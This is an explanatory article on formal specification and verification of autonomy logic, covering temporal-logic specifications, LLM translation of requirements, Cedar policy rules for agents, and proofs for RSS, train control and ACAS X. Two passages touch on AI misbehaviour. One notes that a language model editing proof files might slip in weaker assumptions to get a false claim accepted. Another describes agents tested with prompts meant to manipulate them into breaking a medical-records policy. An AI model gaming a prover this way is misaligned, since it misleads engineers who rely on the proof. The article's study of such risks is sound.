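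Logicians describe this as a game. At each step the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs, based only on what has happened so far. A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Consistency is a much weaker condition, requiring only that at least one possible run satisfies the specification. The rule "never be in a collision" is consistent but unrealizable on a busy highway, which is why RSS replaced it with rules about blame.

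There are two ways to repair the warning rule. The operator can weaken it, for example by asking for a warning whenever the signal drops below a certain strength. Or the engineers can add an assumption that the signal is below that strength in a given second if and only if the link is down in the next. A controller could then obey the original rule by warning whenever the signal is that weak, but somebody has to check whether the assumption is true of real radio links.

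A formula can pass all three checks and still be wrong. In the head-on rule for unmanned aircraft, a programmer might type "Left" instead of "Right". The formula would be consistent, apply to real encounters, and be easy for a controller to obey. But it would steer the aircraft into the path of anyone following the real rule.

### Showing people example runs

Someone who cannot write temporal logic may still be able to judge whether a flight is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that relies on this ability. The program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user example runs, which the user labels as acceptable or not. The user may also answer questions in ordinary language. After each label, the program eliminates every candidate that is inconsistent with it.

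The sentence "the drone hovers until it receives permission to land" has at least two candidate formulas. One requires permission to arrive eventually, while the other allows the drone to keep hovering if permission never comes. The program can show the policy's author a run in which permission never comes and the drone hovers throughout. If the author accepts this run, the program discards the stricter formula. If every answer removed half of the candidates, twenty answers would narrow a million candidates to one. The method finds the right formula only if it was among the original candidates and the author labels the runs correctly.

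The opposite approach is to start from a formula and use a computer to show which behaviours the formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, which displays example behaviours so that a formula's author can compare them with what they intended. The paper's formulas describe dangerous traffic scenarios and use the RSS safe distance. The researchers were trained in logic but still needed the tool to correct their drafts.

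### Can people check a formula by reading it?

Researchers often claim that people can understand formal specifications more easily than, say, a neural network. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial and practice questions.

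Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid", and when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. For a safety check this is the worse kind of error, because the reader approves a rule that permits harm.

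Scores rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was only 0.28. The thirteen participants who were familiar with these methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Many participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

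Earlier studies, which Siu and colleagues summarise, tested only people with some training. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z, an older specification language, often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the kind of training did. Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers who knew LTL. They were fairly good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas, which is what writing a specification involves.

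In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples, using 55 adults and a similar game. One group just judged each specification as valid or invalid. The other groups had to draw three winning routes for the blue player before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the specification.

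| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and guessing would have given 50%. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, people who drew correct routes were more likely to give the wrong answer, probably because they had found winning routes and stopped looking for a losing one. One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

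Both experiments put mostly inexperienced people through a single session, and neither gave them a model checker. Both also used winning a game as a stand-in for the designer's intent, because the researchers needed correct answers to score against. A team of engineers with tools and several months would presumably do better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that outsiders can check a published formula just by reading it.

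Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could pick out edge cases for people to examine, such as runs that satisfy a formula by the smallest margin. STL's numerical scores would make these runs easy to find. Neither study tested this approach, but it seems more promising than asking people to invent examples, since the participants' main weakness was failing to look for bad ones.

### Language models as translators

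Writing formulas is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to draft them. Reported accuracy ranges from about 25% to over 95%, partly because "correct" can mean three things. A formula is syntactically valid if a tool can parse it. It agrees with a reference if it matches an expert's formula or is logically equivalent to it. It agrees with the intent if it allows exactly what the policy's authors wanted to allow.

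Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems and had GPT-4o translate them into LTL. It translated 49 (44%) correctly. It found 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements but often combined them wrongly. In the team's own system, Req2LTL, a language model only breaks each sentence into a tree of conditions, time scopes and basic facts, which engineers can inspect as a diagram. Fixed rules then check the tree and turn it into a formula. Ma and colleagues report that on real aerospace requirements, all of the system's formulas were syntactically valid and 88.4% had the right meaning.

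An example from Ma and colleagues shows how hard it is to define the right meaning. The requirement is that in a certain navigation mode the output "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula requires this immediately, while the reference formula requires it eventually. They count GPT-4o's version as wrong because the system may need time to choose, but the reference formula sets no deadline for the choice.

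In the other example, an aircraft uses two inertial navigation modules and must take a weighted average of their angles, "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses the until operator for "unless". That operator requires one of the two exceptions to occur eventually, so the aircraft violates the formula if it keeps using both modules and GPS never comes back. The engineers are unlikely to have wanted this. GPT-4o's formula avoids the problem by requiring the average whenever both modules are in use and neither exception applies, yet it counts as a mistranslation. If other reference formulas have similar problems, a high score against them is weak evidence that a translation captures what the engineers meant.

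A formula can also have the right structure but be useless because its terms are undefined. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. Many translators produce $\Diamond(\textit{prop}_1 \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{prop}_2)$, which no tool can check against a real robot. GinSign finds the structure, then links each placeholder to the actions and objects in the robot's vocabulary, where the bag is a "backpack" and shipping is a "loading dock". English and colleagues report that 95.5% of its final formulas were logically equivalent to the reference. Logical equivalence is a fairer test than comparing symbols because it accepts the same rule written differently.

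Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, show how much the choice of test matters. They trained a small open model to translate requirements into STL, using separate tools for calculations such as unit conversion. For example, "above 10,000 feet and at least 200 knots within half an hour" becomes

$$\Diamond_{[0,1800]}(\textit{altitude} > 3048 \wedge \textit{speed} \ge 102.89),$$

in seconds, metres and metres per second. Their benchmark, STL-Bench, has 28,880 pairs of requirements and formulas in English and Chinese, from six fields of engineering. A program compared each answer with the reference, and people then judged the meaning of 100 random answers in each language. These are the results for English:

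| Model | Same structure as the reference | Whole formula matches | Meaning correct, as judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 33% | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 26% | 53% |

ReasonSTL scores twice as high as Claude Opus 4.7 on the matching test, but human judges rate them equal. ReasonSTL had learned to write formulas in the benchmark's form, while Claude often wrote correct ones in a different form. The scores also depend on the choice of requirements. On DeepSTL, an older benchmark with simpler sentences, a version of ReasonSTL matched 81% of the references and Claude matched 66%. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

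Even the human judgements in STL-Bench do not fully measure intent. Ye and colleagues generated each formula from a template, then had a language model write an English sentence to fit it. The judges could check whether an answer fitted the sentence, but they had no policy author to ask what the sentence was for. Ye and colleagues also had people write roughly 200 requirements by hand, and the three models in the table matched between 51% and 54% of the references for those.

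With error rates like these, a language model can draft a specification, but no one should rely on the draft unchecked. Syntactic validity is the easiest part to guarantee, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning.

### Rules for software agents

Companies now use the same kind of translation to control software agents, in which a language model acts by calling other software. Amazon offers a related service for chatbots called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model turns a company document, such as a staff leave policy, into logical rules, and a solver checks the chatbot's answers against them. Both the document and each answer must be translated into logic, and the solver cannot detect a translation mistake that leaves the logic consistent.

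Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, applied the idea to an agent that reads and writes medical records. All three work for Sondera, which built the system. The system produces rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon in which each rule permits or forbids an action under certain conditions. A separate program applies the rules to every action the agent attempts, so an attacker cannot bypass them by tricking the language model.

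One language model drafts the rules. Cedar's tools then check the draft for syntax errors and references to things that do not exist, and use exact methods to find contradictions and vacuous rules. A second language model, rather than an exact method, checks whether the draft matches the original policy, and the first model revises the draft.

The policy's 88 rules came from another research team, not a hospital. Hong and colleagues had produced them with GPT-5.2 and a hazard analysis, and had programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on recordings of agents at work, including some in which the prompts tried to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. The agent attempted to write to a medical record in 99 of those, and the Cedar rules blocked all 99.

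However, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 recordings in which an agent attempted to write during an ordinary task. A single rule against all writing would have blocked 100% of both. Blocking 99 out of 99 is therefore no evidence that the rules can distinguish harmful writes from harmless ones. The rules blocked so many ordinary writes partly because they require the user's confirmation before any write, and an agent in a recording cannot respond to a refusal by asking for it. A live agent might ask and then succeed. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, not whether the agent could still do its job, and they warn that developers tend to switch off rules that are too strict.

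They also published the rules, with comments that show where the code departs from the policy:

- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only the information it needs. The Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time, a limit that the team chose because legitimate requests in the recordings were well below it.
- The policy tells the agent to confirm that a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids duplicates altogether.
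- The policy allows the agent to mark an order as urgent only if the user said so. The program decides this by searching the user's messages for words such as "hurry" and "rush", so "there's no rush" might count as a request for urgency.
- An earlier rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for them. The team replaced it because it contradicted the policy.

Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules. They cover topics such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, and a rule about them would have to judge the content of what the agent writes.

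*AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that derives a formal target from documents people have reviewed, and links every part of the target to its source sentences, before any rules are written. When a draft of the rules fails a check, the system sends the language model a counterexample and keeps the target fixed. In all 221 tasks where the system was given a formal target, it produced rules that met it. When it also had to work out the intended policy, its rules were equivalent to a reference policy in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same language model wrote the rules directly. The drop from 100% to 89% comes from the difficulty of getting the target right, although the two sets of tasks differ.

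### Systems that have no specification to recover

All of these methods assume that specification writers have a definite intention that better tools could extract. Galois, a formal verification company, disputes this in its essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. It argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels are unusual because they have clear boundaries, their users agree on what they should do, and simple mathematics can describe it. For most other systems, Galois doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification.

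Galois' experience with clients is part of the evidence. The clients' specifications range from two slides to 7,000 pages. When Galois' engineers report that the system does something the specification rules out, the client often replies that it doesn't matter, or that the design changed six months ago. When the engineers ask whether a certain behaviour should be allowed, the client may never have thought about it.

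The essay's main example is PDF, the document format, which was hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard and many working reader programs. Users blame the reader program when a file does not open, so every program tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most of the files as either good or bad. Galois worked for several years on a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but its formal specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do.

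Much of this applies to autonomy logic. The people who wrote a rule may have no settled view on whether a particular case counts as a "safe gap" or "approximately head-on", or whether it falls under the unwritten exceptions that pilots call airmanship. If an engineer shows them a run and asks for a label, they will have to decide on the spot, and two of them may disagree.

But a safety policy need not describe everything a machine does. Galois concedes that most systems obey some formal specification for their core functions, and RSS covers only a small part of driving. In *using formal methods*, Wayne, who trains engineers in these methods, recommends starting with a high-level specification of some features of an existing system, and considers even that very useful. Also, no one could force PDF readers to behave alike, whereas aviation and road authorities can decide what a rule means and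 require manufacturers to follow it, which creates a specification where none existed. The case for insisting on a formal specification from the start is stronger for a machine that can kill people than for most systems, where Galois doubts it would be worthwhile.

The argument is most convincing about what happens if AI can write proofs in large numbers. Galois expects that engineers would quickly verify every compiler and kernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The AutoCedar results fit this prediction. If the prediction holds for autonomous machines, most of the remaining work would fall to the people who decide what the rules should require in cases nobody has yet considered.

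## Proving that decision logic obeys its specification

Once people agree on a formula, someone has to prove that the decision logic satisfies it. Most such proofs depend on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and no permitted step can make false. In the drone example, the invariant was that $d$ stays above 10. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hardest part. For driving, "the cars have not collided" does not work, because a car travelling at 108 km/h one metre behind another satisfies this condition but may violate it a moment later.

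### Why a car that follows RSS does not hit the car in front

For a single lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build their proof on the safe gap. A gap can stop being safe for a while, so they show that safe moments keep recurring and that no collision happens between one and the next. They assume that nobody reverses, that the front car never brakes harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, and that the rear car always makes the proper response. The argument is an induction:

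1. At first the rear car is stationary, so it has hit nobody. The proper response forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation, so the moment $t_1$ when it sets off is safe.
2. Suppose that some later moment $t_i$ is safe. If the gap stays safe for ever after, there is no collision, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
3. Otherwise, let $t_b$ be the moment when the gap becomes unsafe. The rear car responds properly until a moment $t_e$, when either the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. There is no collision between $t_b$ and $t_e$. The gap was safe until just before $t_b$, and a safe gap is by definition one that is long enough for a rear car that responds in this way.
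4. If the gap is safe at $t_e$, that moment is $t_{i+1}$. If the car has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe, and the front car cannot roll back into it. The moment when it sets off again is then $t_{i+1}$, and the argument returns to step 2.

Step 3 fails if the front car brakes harder than the rear car assumed. In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second with a gap of 79.1 metres, and the rear car assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres rather than 56.25. A rear car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rules allow then needs 11.25 metres more than it has, and it hits the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. A rear car that brakes harder than the minimum may still stop in time, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

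This argument is short enough to check by hand, though reviewers later found gaps in the RSS paper's proofs.

### Model checking: NASA's ICAROUS

The RSS proof involves two cars and four parameters. Real decision software also has modes, priorities and special cases, which a model checker can check more reliably than a person can. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz used the model checker Spin on ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for unmanned aircraft.

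Some ICAROUS modules watch for other aircraft or plan routes around no-fly areas. A module called Cognition decides what the aircraft should do next, and another called Guidance turns the decision into flight commands. Cognition has a piece of code called a handler for each task, such as taking off, starting the flight plan or landing. Each handler has a trigger condition, and if several of these conditions are true at once, the handler with the highest priority runs.

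The software already contained formally verified algorithms for avoiding traffic and no-fly areas, but its handlers did not work together properly. The handler meant to start the flight plan after take-off never ran by itself, so the developers had added code to run it directly.

Humphrey and Muñoz modelled only Cognition, Guidance and the simulator that drives them. They left out other aircraft, no-fly areas and the aircraft's own position. In the model, the aircraft takes one, two or three steps to reach its next waypoint, and Spin tries every possibility. They translated the C++ and Python code by hand, keeping its structure and most of its names so people could compare the model with the code.

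They wrote eight properties in linear temporal logic. Two of them are

$$\Diamond(\textit{phase} = \text{flight}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond(n = 1) \wedge \Box(n \le 1),$$

where $n$ counts how often Cognition sends out the flight plan. The first requires the aircraft to enter the flight phase eventually, and the second requires Cognition to send the plan exactly once. Others require the aircraft to reach the last waypoints in order, and not to register a landing before the end of the plan. All eight are about the order of events. None requires the aircraft to keep clear of anything, since the model contains nothing to hit.

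The model had three faults, and each came to light only after Humphrey and Muñoz had repaired the one before:

- The trigger for the flight-plan handler waited for the mission phase to change to "flight", but no code ever made that change. After take-off the model ran for ever with every trigger false.
- Once the phase did change, the trigger stayed true, so the handler kept restarting and sending the plan again.
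- When the landing handler interrupted the flight-plan handler, the software marked the interrupted handler as finished without running its closing routine. Cognition therefore never recorded that the plan had ended.

The first signs of all three appeared in ordinary simulation of the model. Spin's counterexamples then identified the sequence of events responsible, and its exhaustive search showed that the repaired model satisfied the properties, which simulation could not have done.

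Humphrey and Muñoz put the repairs into an experimental version of the real software, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The failed test was one of nine involving the module that watches for other aircraft, which they had left out of the model. They had not yet found the cause and planned to add that module to the model.

Spin could confirm that the aircraft reaches waypoint 4 before waypoint 5, but it could not finish checking the order of all the waypoints in even this small model, despite having much more memory. In the worst case, Spin's running time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators in the formula. The model was also easy to check because it runs as a single process. On a real aircraft, the modules run at the same time and exchange messages, so events can happen in many more orders. Some of those orders occasionally make the integration tests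 fail, and Humphrey and Muñoz chose Spin because it suits that problem.

### Constraint solving: every environment within stated bounds

Spin needed a fixed flight plan, and the model did not include the surroundings. A constraint solver can treat the surroundings as unknowns. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues use this approach to check whether a single drone's mission policy, the program that flies the mission, meets its requirements in every environment within certain limits.

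Their model covers the drone's movement through three-dimensional space in steps, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and limits on altitude. If the drone can no longer recover safely, it enters an emergency state, which counts as failure. In outline, they ask an SMT solver whether

$$\exists\, e, r:\;\; \textit{Bounds}(e) \,\wedge\, \textit{Flight}(e, r) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\textit{Requirements}(r).$$

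Here $e$ is an environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and $r$ is a flight that the policy could produce in it. If the solver finds values for both, engineers get a flight that fails the mission and the environment in which it happens. If it determines that no such values exist, the mission succeeds in every environment within the bounds.

Testing cannot cover every case. Three obstacles can be arranged in about 166 million ways on a grid measuring 10 by 10 by 10 cells, so a thousand simulated missions would try 0.0006% of the arrangements. If the drone fails in only one of them, a solver that finishes its search will find the failure, but those simulations will almost certainly miss it.

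A proof also holds only within its bounds. If it covers up to three obstacles, it doesn't apply to a site with four, so whoever flies the drone must have reason to believe there are no more than three. If the model moves the drone in steps and checks for collisions only at each position, it can miss a collision with a thin obstacle between two positions.

### Deductive proof: when should a train brake?

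Engineers call trains, cars and aircraft hybrid systems because the vehicles move continuously while their software makes decisions at separate moments. Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes both the motion and the decisions in one language, and the theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, implement it.

A system in dL looks like a short program. It can set a variable ($x := 5$), test a condition ($?F$), choose between two actions ($\alpha \cup \beta$), perform one action after another ($\alpha;\beta$) or repeat an action any number of times ($\alpha^*$). It can also let time pass while quantities change according to differential equations. For example, $\{p' = v,\; v' = -b \;\&\; v \ge 0\}$ describes a train whose position $p$ changes at speed $v$ while it brakes at rate $b$, without going backwards. The formula $[\alpha]F$ means $F$ is true after every run of $\alpha$,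 and $\langle\alpha\rangle F$ means $F$ is true after at least one.

*European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) uses dL to study the European standard for controlling trains at up to 320 km/h. At the standard's most advanced level, a radio centre gives each train a stretch of track to use, called its movement authority. These authorities move along with the trains and replace fixed sections of track. If every train stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap, no trains can collide. This reduces a problem about any number of trains to one about a single train and the radio centre.

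An authority includes a point $e$ and a speed $d$. Beyond $e$ the train may go no faster than $d$, which is zero if it has to stop there. The specification is therefore

$$p \ge e \;\rightarrow\; v \le d.$$

Platzer and Quesel first asked when a train can still obey this by braking fully. They applied the rules of the logic until no motion was left in the formula, only a condition on the train's present state. For a train that has not yet passed $e$, with a working brake and no negative speeds, KeYmaera proved that

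$$[\,p' = v,\; v' = -b \;\&\; v \ge 0\,]\,(p \ge e \rightarrow v \le d) \;\;\leftrightarrow\;\; v^2 - d^2 \le 2b\,(e - p).$$

The condition on the right means that the distance needed to slow from $v$ to $d$ does not exceed the remaining distance. It is the invariant for the whole system.

A real controller cannot brake at the last possible instant, because it checks the train's state only every so often. Let $\varepsilon$ be the longest time between checks and $A$ the train's greatest acceleration. Platzer and Quesel proved that the controller keeps the invariant true if and only if it starts braking at a distance $SB$ from $e$ that satisfies

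$$SB \;\ge\; \frac{v^2 - d^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A\,\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon v\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The last bracket is how far the train can travel before the next check if it accelerates the whole time. The factor $A/b$ accounts for the extra distance it then needs to brake because it has gained speed.

For example, a train travelling at 80 metres per second (288 km/h) that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 3,200 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and its controller checks every two seconds, the delay adds 241.5 metres. When $d$ is zero, the formula matches the one for $D_r$, the rear car's stopping distance in RSS, except that the time between checks replaces the driver's response time.

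The "if and only if" makes this result more useful than a finding that one setting is safe. A model checker normally needs a number for each parameter, and its counterexample shows only that those numbers fail. The proof covers every train and shows that any smaller $SB$ leads to a violation in the model. Platzer and Quesel note that the official specification did not state these conditions, although safety depends on them. Their first model, which followed the specification's informal description, was unsafe. Because the model is simplified, this does not mean that real trains were overrunning their authorities.

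Another condition bars the radio centre from replacing an authority with one that a train might be unable to obey, such as an order to stop instantly. Because of radio delays, the centre doesn't know exactly where each train is, so the condition uses only the old and new authorities and the braking rate.

A controller that never let trains move would also be safe, so Platzer and Quesel proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the radio centre keeps extending its authority. They then allowed for wind, friction and other disturbances that change the train's acceleration by up to $u$. The same formula works with $b - u$ in place of $b$ and $A + u$ in place of $A$. With $u$ at 0.1 m/s², the train in the example has to start braking 3,824 metres before $e$, about 380 metres earlier than without disturbances.

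### ACAS X: checking a table that nobody designed for proof

Platzer and Quesel could design their controller around the proof, but the US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X, its new collision-avoidance system for airliners, with other goals in mind. The pilot flies the aircraft, and ACAS X gives vertical instructions called advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Choosing one of 16 advisories, or none, is still the kind of decision that autonomy logic makes.

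An optimisation program worked out those decisions in advance. The designers estimated how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and set a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The program then scored every advisory in a very large number of situations. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores and interpolates between the nearest entries. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied a version with two tables used one after the other, one of 698,819 points and one of about 38 million. Proving each combination safe separately was not feasible.

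They worked out instead where each advisory is safe, without looking at the tables. A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose that the pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The lowest path that still complies is a curve, as the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$, followed by a straight climb. Let $h_n(t)$ be the aircraft's height on this path after $t$ seconds. Let $r$ be the other aircraft's present distance, $r_v$ the speed at which the two approach each other, and $h$ the other aircraft's relative height, with all lengths in feet. The advisory is safe if

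$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \;\;\vee\;\; h - h_n(t) < -100.$$

At every moment, the other aircraft must be either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. If both start level at the same height and approach at 1,000 knots, and the pilot reacts at once, they must start at least 9,900 feet (1.6 nautical miles) apart. The safe region is smaller in the fuller model because the pilot may take five seconds to react and may accelerate up or down in the meantime.

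Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that no near-collision can occur if the encounter starts in a safe region and each new advisory is safe when ACAS X issues it. The proof allows any number of advisory changes and any acceleration that complies with the advisories. The formula is slow to test because it contains "for all $t$", so the researchers also described the edges of each region directly, as straight lines and parabolas, and proved that the two descriptions are equivalent.

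With the direct description, a computer could check whether the advisory at each point in the table belonged to the set of safe ones. An advisory that passed was safe under the model's assumptions, and one that failed gave Jeannin and colleagues a counterexample to send to the ACAS X developers, with whom they worked closely.

A disagreement does not necessarily mean a collision. If two aircraft are already too close, no advisory can help. The first comparison also rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, even if ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, added a more lenient test, which accepts an advisory as long as a later one can still correct it. They report that this uncovered relevant and unexpected behaviour in ACAS X.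 The number of counterexamples depends on which test the researchers use, so a count alone would be hard to interpret.

Agreement between ACAS X and the model is limited evidence of safety, because the model assumes perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight and has no collision-avoidance system. The model also ignores the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close. Most planes do fly straight most of the time, which is how Jeannin and colleagues justify the straight-line assumption, but near-collisions are rare and aircraft may well be turning in a larger share of them. The comparison also covers only the points in the table, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them. Verifying a version of ACAS X that replaces the table with a neural network requires other methods.

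### Cost, and proofs written by language models

KeYmaera checked the train study's 13 results in about 75 minutes altogether. Six required no human help, and the other seven required between 2 and 19 interventions each. These figures exclude the time Platzer and Quesel spent building the model and deciding what to prove.

The ACAS X proof took much more work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that it required hundreds of hours of human interaction with KeYmaera X. The method in that paper takes an aircraft's path and automatically produces the direct description of its safe region, which Jeannin and colleagues had worked out by hand. Researchers can also save effort by reusing old proofs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X theorem for the formula with "for all $t$" to prove that the version with the direct description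 is safe.

Language models could further reduce the work, because much of it consists of proposing a proof step, seeing the prover reject it and trying another. The prover checks every step, whether a person or a model proposed it, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem unless the prover has a bug. An accepted proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file.

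Those definitions and assumptions may not be the ones that people approved. An engineer might ask a language model to prove that the train in the example is safe if it starts braking 3,200 metres before $e$. This claim is false, but it becomes true if the model adds the assumption $\varepsilon = 0$, meaning that the controller reacts instantly. The prover would accept the proof, but a real train that checks every two seconds could overrun its authority by 241.5 metres. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any claim can be proved from them. Many provers also let an author mark a step as unfinished or add an axiom without proof, and either can hide a gap in the proof.

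People make these mistakes too. A language model may make them more often if it keeps changing the file until the prover accepts it, since a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove. AutoCedar avoids part of this problem by not letting the model change the formal target.

Anyone who relies on such a proof should compare the final theorem with the approved one, symbol by symbol, and look for new axioms and unfinished steps. They should also use a solver to find a situation in which all the assumptions hold, and run the prover on their own computer. They can do all this without following the proof itself, which may be thousands of lines long.

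Even a proof that passes these checks applies only to the formal model. A language model might have saved the ACAS X researchers many hours of work with the prover, but someone would still have had to find out how often real aircraft turn during an encounter.

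## Decisions made by neural networks

People wrote the ICAROUS handlers and the train controller rule by rule. A neural network computes its decisions from thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) warns that engineers cannot trace any of the code in such a component to a requirement. Some networks do a narrow job, such as replacing the tables of a collision-avoidance system. Others turn camera images directly into steering commands for a car, which engineers call end-to-end driving.

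### No formula for "pedestrian"

RSS and the ACAS X proof start from distances and speeds, whereas an end-to-end network starts from pixels, so the rule "brake for pedestrians" needs a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. A colour image with a million pixels is a list of three million whole numbers between 0 and 255. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every such list is technically an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. One could write in logic that a pedestrian has a head and legs, but then "head" needs a definition in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem.

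Researchers therefore often prove something else, called local robustness. For a given image $x$ and a small number $\delta$, they show that the network $N$ gives the same answer for every image $x'$ in which no pixel differs by more than $\delta$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\rightarrow\; N(x') = N(x).$$

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that robustness does not require characterising a set of images. Proving robustness also gives little assurance that the network recognises pedestrians. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

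*CAMUS* proposes defining a pedestrian as whatever a simulator draws when someone places a pedestrian in the scene. A proof then covers the pedestrians that the simulator can draw. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network, trained only to recognise stop signs, as the specification for the network that drives. The property to prove might be that the car slows down whenever the second network detects a stop sign. Regulators could provide such reference networks, but the specification would not cover any stop sign that the reference network fails to detect.

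### How a solver checks a network

The problem of definition does not arise when the inputs are already distances and angles, as in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advisories took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some certified flight computers, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked a prototype of these networks.

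Each network has five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, its direction $\theta$, its heading $\psi$ relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The outputs are scores for five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A separate network is used for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

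One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an aircraft straight ahead and coming closer. In feet, radians and feet per second, it is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \,\wedge\, |\theta| \le 0.06 \,\wedge\, \psi \ge 3.10 \,\wedge\, v_{\text{own}} \ge 980 \,\wedge\, v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \;\rightarrow\; \textit{clear}\text{ does not have the lowest score}.$$

The solver searches for inputs that satisfy the left side and violate the right side. The network's 300 hidden neurons make this difficult. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and then applies the function $\max(0, z)$, known as a ReLU. If $z$ is positive, the neuron is active and outputs $z$; otherwise it outputs zero. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the whole network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

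A tiny network shows how the cases arise. It has one input $x$ and two neurons, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and its output is their sum. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. If only the first neuron is active, the output is $x$, and if only the second is active, it is $-x$. Both can be in the same state only at $x = 0$, where the output is 0. The output is at most 1 in all four cases, so the property holds.

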